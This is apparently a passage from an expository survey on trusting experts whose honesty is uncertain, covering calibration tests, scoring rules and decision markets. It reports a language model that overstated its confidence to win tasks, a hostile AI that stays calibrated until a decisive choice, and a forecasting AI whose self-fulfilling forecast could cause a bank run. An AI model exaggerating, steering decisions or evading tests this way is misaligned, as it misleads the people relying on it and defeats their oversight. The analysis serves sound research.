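If it can't average over α but is sure that α is between 0.6 and 0.8, the barrier rule is a reasonable hedge, because it is never more than 0.6 worse than the best rule for the true α. Ignoring the hydrologist could be 0.76 worse, and believing him could be 1.18 worse. A principal who doesn't want to specify any α can compare the payoffs with an honest expert and with an adversarial one, and decide how much of one she would give up for the other. Fudenberg and Liang work out all such combinations of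 payoffs for medical treatment, where a designer who worries more about the worst case relies on the AI only for groups in which the probability of needing treatment is close to one half.

A principal who watches an expert for long enough might learn how far to trust him. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) considers a learner who updates on what an expert does. If the expert occasionally makes honest mistakes, the learner only learns more slowly. But an expert who is sometimes adversarial can steer the beliefs of a learner who takes everything he does at face value. The paper therefore proposes that the learner also estimate how trustworthy the expert is.

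The principal must also know how often an honest expert would make each report. Suppose the doctor's AI is honest with probability 0.75. She should treat a report of 1 as 0.75 if an honest AI would always know whether the patient is sick, but as 0.64 if an honest AI's beliefs would be spread evenly from 0 to 1. If she wrongly assumed that an honest AI would always know, she would be guaranteed 0.758 instead of 0.767, losing more than half of what the AI could add to her own judgment.

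This requirement is hard to meet for a new expert or one whose abilities are unclear. An honest but overconfident hydrologist also reports 1 too often, and the town can't correct for that unless it knows how overconfident he is. In the model, the principal can't learn this by checking reports against known data.

Finally, α may depend on how the principal uses the reports. Dworczak and Smolin treat it as fixed, which makes sense if an AI system is either sound or corrupted before anyone consults it, but less sense if the expert decides whether to lie after seeing what he would gain. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user hands it a task. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or competent. If she assumed that confident reports were always honest, she would blame each failure on bad luck, and the agent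 could exaggerate without damaging its reputation for honesty.

Arghal and his co-authors also put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. An agent like this gains by getting work, not by doing harm, so the worst-case rule is stricter than necessary for it. But if a user estimated α while ignoring the agent's reports, when it had nothing to gain by lying, her estimate would be too high once she began to act on them.

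## Whether tests can expose or contain a bad expert

A principal who can't assign a value to α might use a test to learn what kind of expert she has. Exposing a bad expert this way is much harder than containing one. Even a test that can't identify the expert's type may protect her, if an expert has to behave fairly well to pass it.

### Checking reports against known totals

The simplest test compares the expert's reports with figures the principal already has. In Fudenberg and Liang's medical example, 40% of patients need a treatment. The treatment is worth 1 for a patient who needs it and −1 for anyone else. A hostile AI passes this test by reporting that all the patients who need treatment are in the wrong group.

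Since the check does not detect the lie, Fudenberg and Liang limit how many patients the AI can influence. The designer chooses which patient attributes the AI may use, and the AI can do little good or harm with an attribute that singles out only a few patients.

| Share of patients the attribute singles out | Payoff if honest | Payoff if adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
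| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 |

In the middle row, the known total does help. The AI can't get the remaining patients treated, because half of that group would be more than the known 40%. In the bottom row the remaining group is only 60%, so the AI can get either group treated. If the designer weights the two payoffs by α, she should ignore the AI when α is below 1/2, use the narrow attribute up to 2/3, and use the broad one above that. (All of this supposes that the attribute separates the patients as sharply as it possibly could.)

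If less than a third of patients need the treatment, the compromise loses its appeal. When 25% need it, an attribute that singles out 1% of patients has a possible gain and a possible loss of 0.01 each, and every additional percent adds equally to both. A designer who decides by α should then let the AI influence either the full 25% or nobody, depending on whether α is above or below 1/2. The 1% attribute suits a designer who has a fixed limit on the harm she will accept.

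The designer can do better with an attribute that can prove a patient needs treatment but can never rule it out. Suppose that 25% need treatment, α is 1/2, and no patient's probability can fall below 13%. The best attribute of this kind singles out 13% of patients. The designer gains 0.134 if an honest AI has them treated, and loses only 0.098 if the AI is an adversary, because some of the patients it gets treated do need it. She can benefit from the AI whenever α is above 1/3 if she chooses such attributes well.

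### Calibration

The hostile AI's lie would not survive a look at the results. It reported that two thirds of a group needed treatment when none of them did, and the designer would notice after treating a few. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the occasions on which he gives an event probability p, it happens a fraction p of the time. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, measure the departure from this by

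C = Σ (ρ(p) − p)² · n(p)/t,

where n(p) is the number of times in t periods that he forecast p, and ρ(p) is the fraction of those times that the event happened.

Experts who aren't trying to fool anyone can fail badly. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that optimistic pundits gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time. Pessimists gave a 70% probability to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

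But a forecaster can pass without being much use. Suppose a river floods every other year. Someone who always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, and so is someone who says 0 before each dry year and 1 before each flood. A third forecaster, who says 0.1 and 0.9 instead, has a C of 0.01. He scores worse than the one who always says 0.5, though his forecasts would be much more useful to a town.

In 1998 Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster who doesn't know how often the river floods can still become almost perfectly calibrated on every possible sequence of events by choosing his forecasts partly at random. He needs the randomness because, if his forecasts were predictable, there would be a sequence in which the river floods whenever he says less than 1/2 and doesn't flood otherwise. Every forecast would then be off by at least 1/2, and C would be at least 1/4.

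The proof uses the minimax theorem again. It treats forecasting as a game in which nature picks the sequence of floods and the forecaster tries to keep C small. If nature had to announce its strategy first, possibly a random one, he could calculate each year's probability of a flood given the past and report it to the nearest hundredth. Over enough years he would be nearly calibrated, by the law of large numbers. He can do this against any strategy nature might announce, so by the minimax theorem he has one randomised method that works without any announcement.

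The principal can make the test stricter by checking selected years separately. Suppose two dry years always alternate with two flood years. A constant forecast of 0.5 is then right on average in odd years and in even years, but it fails if the principal checks only the years that follow two dry ones, because a flood always comes in those years. Yet Foster and Vohra report that an ignorant forecaster can pass any countable collection of such checks at once, including the collection of all checks that a computer could carry out.

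### Any test that reliably passes the truth

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that the problem extends beyond calibration tests. If a test gives its verdict after a fixed number of periods, and an honest expert who knows the true process passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever that process is, then someone who knows only how the test works can also pass with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the outcomes.

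Suppose a test lasts one season and may fail an honest expert with probability at most ε = 0.05. The town can't fail everyone who said 0.3 before a flood, because an honest expert who correctly believed 0.3 would then fail 30% of the time. It can fail someone only if he gave the outcome that occurred, flood or dry season, a probability of 0.05 or less. An ignorant forecaster can therefore always pass by saying 0.5.

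Over more seasons, the argument again uses a game between the forecaster and nature. Nature now chooses a process, possibly at random, and wins if the forecaster fails the test. A random choice among processes is itself a process, so if nature announced how it was choosing, he could report the resulting probabilities. He would then pass with probability 1 − ε, because the test passes true probabilities that often. The minimax theorem then gives him a method that works without the announcement. Foster and Vohra add that keeping the test secret doesn't help much, since he can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known ones.

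Requiring a good score also fails, because the town can't set a pass mark unless it knows how predictable the river is. If floods were as unpredictable as coin tosses, an expert who knew this would always say 0.5 and have an average squared error of 0.25, the same as someone who always said 0.5 out of ignorance. Scores are better suited to comparing two forecasters on the same events.

Olszewski and Sandroni get round Sandroni's theorem in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) by constructing a test that an ignorant expert can't reliably pass. However, the test gives a verdict only after infinitely many observations, and the expert must hand over his whole theory at the start, including forecasts for histories that never occur. Shmaya proved in 2008 that an ignorant expert can pass essentially any test that asks for only one forecast at a time, even if the data are endless.

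Another way to expose an ignorant forecaster relies on limits to computing power. Fortnow and Vohra devised a quick test in 2009 that he could pass only if he could factor large numbers efficiently. A town is more likely to benefit from ruling out some of the processes that might govern the river. If it knows that the river follows a pattern people can learn from data, it can make the hydrologist name a date by which he will be able to predict long-run frequencies sharply. Foster and Vohra describe a test of this kind that an informed expert passes and an impostor can't.

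### What an adversary can do while calibrated

Unlike an impostor, who only wants to pass the test, an adversary who knows when the floods will come also wants to do harm. Doing both is difficult with state forecasts. If he is calibrated, a fraction r of the seasons for which he reports r end in a flood, so the town's response to r is the best single action for those seasons. Over all his reports, the town therefore does at least as well as it would have done by taking any one action every season. If 30% of seasons flood, it averages at least 7, which is what it would get by ignoring him. The ignorant forecaster is less worrying for the same reason, since a town that follows his calibrated forecasts loses nothing in the long run.

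The guarantee requires separate checks for decisions with different stakes. Suppose the hydrologist covers two rivers, each of which floods in 30% of years, and that payoffs on the big river count ten times as much. He forecasts 0.6 before every flood on the small river and before two sevenths of the dry years on the big one, and otherwise he forecasts 0.2. Across both rivers, his forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The small river's average payoff rises from 7 to 9.7, but the big river's falls from 7 to 5 (before multiplying by ten). His average forecasts for the two rivers are 0.32 and 0.28, so comparing them with the known flood rates would reveal little. Checking the calibration of his forecasts for each river separately would expose him.

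Extreme forecasts take the longest to check. The town would evacuate and sell the houses for scrap only if the reported probability exceeded 0.998, and it would need around 150 such forecasts to distinguish a true probability of 0.999 from one of 0.98 with any confidence. In the meantime, clipping extreme reports to a trust region protects the town. Calibration is also a weak test of conditional forecasts for actions nobody takes.

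An adversary can also stay calibrated until the decision he cares about arrives. Fudenberg and Liang mention a proposal by Eric Chen and colleagues (2024) to counter this by putting an AI through many trials that it can't distinguish from real tasks or fully remember. A hostile AI then either gives itself away eventually or behaves well to avoid detection. This is harder to do with a human expert such as a hydrologist, who can usually tell whether the river in question exists.

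### Theories that do no harm if they pass

Echenique and Shmaya (2010), in *You won't harm me if you fool me*, accept that a false theory may pass their test and try to ensure that it does no substantial harm. Their decision maker starts with her own theory, and the expert proposes another. A true theory is guaranteed to pass. According to Olszewski and Peski (2011), in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, a very patient decision maker expects to do at least as well by acting on a theory that passes as by acting on her own. But she forms this expectation using her initial theory, and the test gives a verdict only in the infinite long run.

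A test like this can work by comparing likelihoods. Suppose the town believes that every season floods with probability 0.3, independently of the others. After each season, it divides the probability that the expert's theory gave to the seasons observed so far by the probability that its own theory gave them, and it fails him if this ratio shrinks to zero. If his theory is true, he fails with probability zero. If the town's theory is true, he can pass only if his forecasts eventually become almost identical to the town's, in which case following him makes almost no difference.

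This covers an impostor but not an adversary who knows what is coming, because the town's theory gives no weight to anyone knowing this. Suppose three of the next ten seasons will flood. The adversary forecasts 0.49 before each flood, so the town does nothing. He forecasts 0.6 before four of the seven dry seasons, so the town evacuates, and he truthfully forecasts 0 before the other three. His theory makes the ten seasons about 1.35 times as likely as the town's theory does. If he continues like this, the ratio keeps growing and he passes the test, while the town averages 3 a season instead of 7.

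The expert escapes detection because the likelihood ratio is a kind of total score, so he can offset harmful lies with accuracy elsewhere. A calibration check would easily expose him, since a flood followed every forecast of 0.49 and a dry season followed every forecast of 0.6.

### Contracts that make the expert's type matter less

Olszewski and Peski replace the pass or fail verdict with a menu of contracts. The expert can decline them all or choose one with a grace period of any length, during which the principal can't dismiss him. After that, she dismisses him permanently if his forecasts haven't, on average, improved her payoff by more than his basic fee. The fee compensates him for what he could earn elsewhere, and he also gets a small share of any improvement in her payoff beyond the fee.

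An informed expert can choose a grace period long enough that he is unlikely to lose the job through bad luck, and the bonus gives him a reason to forecast honestly. The principal then gets nearly the full value of the expert's knowledge after paying the fee. An ignorant expert may sign up too. Olszewski and Sandroni argued in *Contracts and uncertainty* (2007) that the principal can't prevent this, because any contract that attracts informed experts also attracts ignorant ones. But in Olszewski and Peski's model, an ignorant expert can't lower the principal's long-run average payoff noticeably below what she would get without him.

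This protection extends to an informed adversary because it holds for every sequence of states and every sequence of forecasts, whatever the expert knows or wants. The guarantee that she will benefit from an informed expert applies only if he tries to maximise his own pay.

The weakness of this result is that it allows large losses over a limited period. An adversary could choose a grace period of 100 seasons and hold the town's payoff to 0 instead of 7 in each of them. The total loss of 700 disappears from an average over an infinite future, but it might still matter to the town. Olszewski and Peski prove that if future payoffs count for less than present ones, at any fixed rate, no menu can bring both parts of the result as close to exact as the principal likes. A small bonus leaves the expert with too little at stake. If he gets or pays 1% of the change in the town's payoff, then when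 he causes an evacuation in a dry season, he loses 0.10 and the town loses 9.90. A large bonus would discourage careless advice, but it would also give a good expert much of the benefit. A sufficiently patient principal can still come close to the ideal if she can stop using an expert and take him back later.

### Records of chosen actions

Hedge fund investors use direct selection. They see what the fund earned, but often not what the manager bought. Foster and Young (2007) show in *The Hedge Fund Game* that a manager with no skill can copy a skilled manager's returns without knowing how they were produced.

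Suppose the skilled manager beats a safe investment by 10% every year. The unskilled one starts with $100 million and sells options, which here are promises to pay the buyers if some unlikely event happens, such as a sharp fall in share prices. He chooses an event with a probability of at most 1/11 and collects $10 million for promising to pay $110 million if it happens. Usually it doesn't, and he has $110 million to show his investors. If it does, the fund is wiped out. More generally, he can multiply the fund by any factor x with probability at least 1/x. He therefore has a 38.6% chance of beating the safe investment by 10% a year for ten years in a row.

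Hedge funds commonly charge 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of the excess return. With a safe return of 5%, Foster and Young calculate that the skilled manager earns over $80 million in ten years, while the imitator, who adds no value, can expect over $40 million.

The usual reforms don't solve this. A high-water mark, which allows a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak, has no effect on an imitator whose fund grows every year until it collapses. If investors hold back the bonus for ten years, he gets about $43 million if the fund survives, which makes the bonus worth about $17 million in expectation, on top of the annual fees. (Foster and Young give $43 million as the expected value, but their formula leaves out the chance of collapse.)

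Penalties deter skilled managers as much as unskilled ones. Suppose each manager must deposit $1, which he forfeits if the fund collapses. A skilled manager could have turned that dollar into $2.59 of excess growth over the ten years, so he takes the job only if the fees exceed $1.59. An imitator who doesn't mind risk has the same threshold, because he collects the fees with probability 0.386 and loses the dollar with probability 0.614. The published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no payment scheme based on returns alone can separate skilled managers from imitators. Investors would have to see the managers' positions and strategies.

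One way to test a decision maker is to compare him with a rival who says what he would have done instead. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, studies a government and an opposition that each want the public to think them better informed. The public sees the results of the government's choices, but never what the opposition's would have brought. If both choose at the same time, a simple score can identify the better informed side in the long run. With two options, the government gains points equal to the result when the two choices match and loses that many when they differ, so the government tries to match and the opposition tries to differ. If they know the same things, each can hold the average score to zero, but extra information gives one side an advantage.

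Using such a test to learn which side is better informed makes the public worse off. If everyone knows that one option yields 9 and the other 1, the government has to be unpredictable to avoid losing points. It picks the better option only one time in ten, so the public gets 1.8 on average instead of 9. Babichenko proves that with two options, no scoring test that identifies the better informed side can also guarantee more than half the welfare that well-meant decisions would bring. If the opposition responds after the government has chosen, as oppositions usually do, no scoring test can reliably identify the better informed side.

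There is an exception if each decision is whether to accept a risky project, and the opposition speaks first. A better-informed government can then prove itself by accepting a project whenever it knows that the opposition's advice is wrong, even if this means accepting a bad project that the opposition recommended.

A record of forecasting public events is harder to fake than a fund's returns, as long as the principal chooses the events. If the town's own theory is right, an ignorant hydrologist has at most a 1/K chance of ever making his theory K times as likely as the town's. A fund imitator can also guarantee himself a 1/K chance of multiplying his fund by K, so forecasting does not by itself lower a faker's chance of reaching a given K. But an expert who knew about the floods would reach a K of about 450 after ten seasons with three floods, while ten years of the skilled manager's results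 give a K of only 2.59.

The fund manager who imitates skill also chooses the gamble by which investors will judge him. He can choose one that usually looks like skill, and he never has to mention its 1/11 chance of ruin. A hydrologist who was allowed to pick the rivers could do much the same by forecasting "no flood" for those that flood once a century. But if the town picks the rivers, he has to give a probability for each flood, and a false probability leaves evidence.

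## How paying for accurate forecasts can reward steering

A strictly proper scoring rule is enough to keep a score-seeking expert honest about events the principal's decision doesn't affect, such as floods, but not about what each of her actions would do. She can score only the conditional forecast for the action she takes. His forecasts for the other actions affect her choice but not his score, so he may earn more by steering her away from the best action, even if he has no stake in the decision.

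### Solar or wind

In Chen and colleagues' example, the energy company will invest in solar or wind, whichever has the higher final forecast. Experts forecast in turn, and the company pays each for how much he improves on the previous forecast. It ignores the forecasts for any investment it doesn't make, as Robin Hanson suggested when he proposed such markets in 1999. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. The last expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3.

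If he is honest, the final forecasts are 1/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, and the company invests in wind. He earns 0 because he left the wind forecast unchanged and the company never scores his solar forecast, even though that forecast saved it from a mistake.

Suppose he instead reports 1/3 for solar and says that wind has no chance. The company invests in solar and pays him for correcting that forecast. Under the quadratic rule, an error lowers the expected score by twice its square. The old forecast was off by 1/3, so he expects to earn 2 × (1/3)² = 2/9. His lie about wind doesn't reduce his pay, because nobody builds the wind farm. The company now has a 1/3 chance of profit when it could have had 2/5.

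Any wind forecast below 1/3 would work, so he doesn't need such an extreme lie. He also gains most by steering the company towards whichever action earlier experts misjudged most.

### Predictable failures pay well

A single expert can have the same incentive without any earlier forecasts to correct. Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) is the source of the earlier example in which an expert talks down an action that succeeds half the time, so that the principal takes one that succeeds a quarter of the time. Suppose she pays 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened. If he is honest, he gets 1 + log 0.5, or 0.70, whether the better action succeeds or fails. If he talks it down and is truthful about the worse one, he expects

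0.25 × (1 + log 0.25) + 0.75 × (1 + log 0.75) = 0.756.

The quadratic rule has the same fault. It pays 0.5 for honesty and 0.625 for the lie.

Under a proper scoring rule, an honest forecast of something nearly certain earns more than an honest forecast of a coin toss. An expert who can influence the choice of action therefore prefers the action whose result he can predict best. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who finds traffic on one road hard to predict. He forecasts a terrible jam there, so the drivers all take another road, and he is scored on an easy forecast.

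This incentive can be disastrous when the principal knows little about her actions. Suppose the town has no payoff table and only wants its houses to be standing at the end of the season. The hydrologist believes that they will survive with probability 0.7 if the town does nothing, 0.9 if it builds a barrier and 0 if it demolishes them. If he reports this, the town builds the barrier and he expects a quadratic score of 0.82. But he could say that the houses have a 0.01 chance of surviving demolition and no chance under the other two actions. The town then demolishes them, and he expects a score of 0.9998. He has nothing against the town, but he expects a higher score from demolition because he is certain of its outcome.

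### Why no fixed choice can reward full honesty

A different payment would not fix this. Othman and Sandholm proved that no payment can make honesty about every action strictly best if the principal's decision rule involves no randomness. This holds for any such rule, not just for taking the action with the best forecast.

A counting argument proves it. Suppose there are two actions, and consider only the nine reports that give each action a success probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Each report leads the principal to take one of the two actions, and the forecast for that action is one of three probabilities, so there are only six combinations of action taken and forecast for it. Two of the nine reports, P and P′, must therefore lead to the same combination, and they differ only in their forecast for the action she doesn't take.

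Suppose one expert believes P and another believes P′. The principal takes the same action after either report, and both experts believe that action has the same chance of success. The expected payment for reporting P is therefore the same for both experts, and so is the expected payment for reporting P′. If honesty were strictly best, the first expert would have to expect more from reporting P than from reporting P′, and the second would have to expect less, which is impossible. This holds however the payment depends on the whole report, and adding more actions makes such pairs of reports more common.

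A principal can settle for a weaker condition than strict properness. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, call a payment quasi-strictly proper if the expert loses by lying about an action the principal might take and gains nothing by lying about the others. If the principal always takes the action most likely to succeed, such a payment exists, but it can't pay the expert less for a good action than for a bad one, so it has to work somewhat like a share of the profits.

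### Trying every action with some probability

A principal who wants honest forecasts for every action has to randomise her choice of action. A decision rule has full support if it gives every action a positive probability after every report. Chen and colleagues combine such a rule with an ordinary strictly proper score. The principal divides the score by the probability that the rule gave to the action she took.

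To see why this works, let π(a) be the probability that she takes action a after hearing the report, and let E(a) be the score the expert would expect for his forecast of a if she took it. His expected payment is

Σ π(a) · E(a)/π(a) = Σ E(a).

The probability of choosing each action cancels out of the expert's expected payment, so he expects the same payment as if the decision maker had tried every action and scored every forecast. His report still affects what she is likely to do, but he can't profit from that influence, and each expected score E(a) is highest when his forecast for a is honest.

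Chen and colleagues compare the principal to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If students know that some questions are less likely to be graded, they neglect those questions. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and making the less likely ones worth more when they are graded.

Suppose the energy company chooses the option with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and divides the expert's score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. An honest expert then expects 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, even though the company will probably choose wind. If he says wind has no chance of success, he still expects 2/9 for solar but loses 2 × (2/5)² = 0.32 on wind, for a total of about −0.10. If the company randomised without dividing the scores, he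 would still expect more from lying (0.17) than from honesty (0.02).

The expert only has to believe that every action has some chance of being chosen and that the principal will divide his score by the chosen action's probability. He doesn't need to know the probabilities in advance, so the principal can read the forecasts before deciding how strongly to favour the best action.

With a single expert, she can sometimes rule an action out completely. In an example from Chen and Kash, she chooses each action with probability proportional to its reported chance of success. If the reports are r₁, r₂ and so on, she pays 2Σrᵢ − Σrᵢ² after a success and −Σrᵢ² after a failure. An expert who believes the chances are p₁, p₂ and so on then expects

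2Σrᵢpᵢ − Σrᵢ² = Σpᵢ² − Σ(rᵢ − pᵢ)².

Any error about any action lowers the expert's expected payment, so honesty is strictly best. Given an honest report, a town that used this rule would never demolish its houses, because their reported chance of surviving demolition is 0. But it would build the barrier only 56% of the time and otherwise do nothing, so the houses would survive with probability 0.81, instead of 0.9 if it always built the barrier. Chen and colleagues later proved that reports that rule out an action are always rare, in the sense that there are reports arbitrarily close to them that rule out none.

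### The price of random choice

The principal can make the probability of taking a bad action as small as she likes, but the smaller it is, the larger the payments have to be. If she takes an action 1% of the time, she has to multiply its score by 100. Suppose the town pays $1,000 per point under the quadratic rule, whose scores run from −1 to 1. The hydrologist's forecast for the unlikely action usually earns him nothing, but one time in a hundred he may receive as much as $100,000, or owe as much if he was badly wrong. If the town instead limits every payment to $1,000, a point on its favourite action is worth only about $10, which gives him little incentive to work carefully.

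Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, point to both the highly variable payments and the principal's large possible losses. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, describes insurance that moves the risk from the market's operator to a third party who doesn't mind it. The insurance helps with the variable payments, but somebody still has to carry out the bad action.

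With the payoffs from the town's original table, demolishing it 1% of the time would lower the town's average payoff by about 0.3 per season, a ninth of what an honest and fully informed hydrologist's knowledge was worth. The town would also be tempted to back out, because once it has the hydrologist's forecasts, it has no wish to demolish anything. If he expects it to back out, he again has no reason to be honest about demolition. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment may not be credible.

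The principal should ask for forecasts only about actions it would be willing to take. Random choice then works well for frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as which of two web page designs to show a visitor, but badly for a high-stakes decision made only once. It also relies on the expert caring about money. An adversary can accept lower pay and praise the worst action on the list, which the principal then takes 99% of the time.

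### Forecasting something else

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) lists the available repairs as random choice, compensation for the expert's stake, joint scores for competing forecasters, and proxies. A proxy is something the principal can observe whichever action she takes and can use to help judge how well an action would do. Wang and Pfeiffer propose scoring experts on their forecasts of the proxy, which lets the principal always take the action that looks best.

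In the main version, a company must choose between two product lines and has a private signal about one of them. For example, it might have run a small customer survey and kept the result sealed. The experts forecast the signal, and the company scores their forecasts against it. The company then combines the forecasts with the signal to choose a product line.

Suppose the survey gives the right answer two thirds of the time, whether the product would succeed or fail. An expert who believes that the product will succeed with probability p should forecast a favourable survey with probability

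(2/3)p + (1/3)(1 − p) = (1 + p)/3.

If he reports 0.6, the company can work out that he believes p = 0.8. But his incentive to be accurate is weaker. An error of 0.3 about the product becomes an error of only 0.1 about the survey, which costs him a ninth as much because the quadratic rule squares errors. To make up for this, the company would have to pay nine times as much per point, still far less than a hundred times.

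The proxy must be correlated with the product's success. Given the product's true prospects, it must also be independent of what the experts know, or they could forecast the survey's mistakes instead of the product's success. The company has to report the result honestly even when a false one would save it money. If the signal is about only one product, the experts mustn't know which one when they make their forecasts, because they could then say anything about the other. In effect, the company still randomises, but it randomises which forecast it checks rather than which product it makes.

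A principal who has no signal of her own can get one by paying an expert a share of her profit and keeping that expert out of the forecasting. Or she can keep two experts out of the forecasting and reward them for agreeing with each other. She then uses their answers on earlier tasks to penalise agreement that would have occurred whatever they had seen. Both versions fail if these experts collude with the forecasters. Wang and Pfeiffer tested only the version in which the principal has her own signal, using three simulated forecasters that learned by trial and error. After about five million rounds, the principal's decisions were as good as those of a statistical model given all the signals.

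Della Penna adds that the expert must not influence the result the principal uses to score him. He could do so if a language model reads his report before judging the result. Let ε be the most his report can shift the probabilities of the recorded result, L the most that result can change his pay, and D his own stake in the decision. Honesty is safe if, without this influence, it would earn him over D + 2Lε more than lying would. Raising his pay can outweigh his stake, but not his influence over the judge, because L grows with the pay. If ε is 0.05, honesty must earn him at least a tenth of L more than lying would, however much the principal spends.

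### Forecasts that change the event

So far the expert has influenced events only through the principal's choice of action. A public forecast can also change the very event it is about. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. If the forecast is p, the probability of a run becomes

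f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast p is honest if it is still right after readers react to it, so that f(p) = p. The honest forecasts here are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the quadratic rule, 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected score of 0.82, so even among honest forecasts the rule gives the system no reason to prefer a safe bank to a probable collapse.

The forecast with the highest expected score is dishonest. If the system announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run rises to 0.946. The system scores 1 if the run happens and −1 if it doesn't, so its expected score is 0.892. A forecaster with no interest in the bank would therefore make this announcement, and probably bring the bank down, for a slightly better score.

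*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows why this is common. Suppose an event has probability p, and a forecast of r moves that probability towards r, to αr + (1 − α)p. An expert who reports p is exactly right. If he changes his report slightly, he loses almost no accuracy, because p was already the best report for an event with that probability. But the change also affects how likely the event is. If p is above one half, he is paid more when the event happens, so he gains by making it slightly more likely. Unless p is exactly one half, some exaggeration therefore raises his expected payment under every strictly proper rule.

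Under the quadratic rule, the best report differs from the resulting probability by α times the report's distance from one half, unless that would put the report below 0 or above 1. If p is 0.7 and α is 0.2, the expert reports about 0.77 and the event's probability becomes about 0.71. An extreme forecast can also make the predicted outcome less likely, as when supporters stay at home because their candidate seems sure to win. The expert then moves his report towards one half to keep the result predictable.

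Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 cases with five possible outcomes. The straight-line distance between the best-paid forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

### Paying without a reward for predictability

Chan proposes paying the expert a fixed salary and penalizing him if an audit finds that he misreported. With a fixed salary, he gains nothing by making the event more predictable. He also does best by reporting p, provided that reports further from p are more likely to fail an audit. If he is instead paid by an ordinary score, adding audits reduces his exaggeration but never eliminates it. In the example with p = 0.7, a moderate penalty lowers his report from 0.77 to 0.725.

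The auditor must be able to find out what the expert believed. Investigators might learn this from a financial institution's internal documents. But Chan admits that an inaccurate forecast can look as plausible as an accurate one, and that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. A fixed salary also gives the expert little reason to learn more.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that if there are only two outcomes and the expert's influence is limited, a scoring rule alone can bring the best-paid report as close to an honest one as the principal likes. The penalty for a given error grows exponentially as the forecast rises, so the expert always loses more from inaccuracy than he can gain from influence. Getting closer to honesty takes a steeper rule, which might require the principal to offer millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or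 more outcomes, every scoring rule leaves some error, which is at least proportional to the expert's influence when that influence is small.

They also suggest that developers train a forecasting system by repeatedly replacing its forecast with the probability that the last forecast produced, instead of rewarding it for both its accuracy and its effect on the world. In the bank example, a system that starts below 0.6 ends up at 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 ends up at 0.9. Both forecasts are honest, and the system hasn't chosen between them to improve its score, but the bank's survival still depends on where the training began.

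If a forecast affects an event only through people's response to it, asking for forecasts conditional on each action restores a single right answer. But in 2025 Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules can still fail, even for actions people take and when every action has a positive probability. They compare two repairs. The first divides the score by the action's probability, which the principal must know or estimate without bias. The second subtracts the part of the penalty that comes from the event's unpredictability.

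For the second repair, the principal has to see the same action several times. Suppose that the expert forecasts success with probability r, and that the action succeeds in a fraction h of n trials. She charges him

(h − r)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1).

Part of the first term is due to luck, because even a perfect forecast rarely matches the observed fraction exactly. The second term is an unbiased estimate of that part, so the average charge is the squared difference between his forecast and the true probability. An honest expert expects to pay nothing, whether the action succeeds half the time or always fails. If he forecasts 0.5 and sees 8 successes in 20 trials, he gets a refund of 0.003.

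This removes his incentive to steer but doesn't discourage him from steering. He can still lie about actions the principal never takes, though he no longer gains by it. If the newspaper published such forecasts about many similar banks, he could choose either 0.1 or 0.9 each time without losing pay. That is good enough if the forecaster cares only about his pay. But a hostile one could choose 0.9 every time, and checking his accuracy wouldn't expose him because his forecasts would be right.

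### An expert who also wants approval

Sometimes the principal can predict exactly how an expert will misreport, and the misreporting may then do no harm. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study an expert, such as an AI agent, who reports the probability that his proposed action will succeed. He gets an accuracy score and also benefits if the principal approves the action. They prove that, unless approval is worth too much to him, the best approval rule for the principal always gives some experts a reason to misreport.

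Suppose the principal wants to approve actions with at least a 0.5 chance of success, and approval is worth 0.08 to the expert in units of the quadratic score. If she approved every report of 0.5 or more, experts who believed 0.4 would exaggerate to win approval. She should instead require a report of at least 0.7. An expert who believes 0.5 expects to lose 2 × (0.2)² = 0.08 by reporting 0.7, which equals the value of approval to him. Only experts who believe the chance is above 0.5 find it worthwhile to report 0.7 or more. The principal therefore approves the same actions as she would if she knew the experts' true beliefs, although many of the reports are false.

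Unlike the energy company, this principal scores the report whether or not she approves the action. If she didn't score rejected experts, an expert would lose nothing by claiming 0.7 and failing to persuade her. To set the right bar for approval, she also has to know how much the expert wants it. If approval is worth 0.18 to him instead of 0.08, every expert who believes the probability is 0.4 or more will claim at least 0.7, and she should have set the bar at 0.8.

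## Paying the expert for the result of his recommendation

The energy company asked its experts for more than it needed, because it only has to know whether solar or wind is the better investment. Chen and colleagues also consider a company that asks one expert which to build, follows his advice and gives him a percentage of the profit. If he believes that solar has a 1/3 chance of success and wind 2/5, and success is worth the same either way, he earns more on average by recommending wind.

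The company can follow the expert's recommendation every time. It doesn't need the random choice that full forecasts required, because it no longer asks him about the action it doesn't take.

### Which preferences allow this

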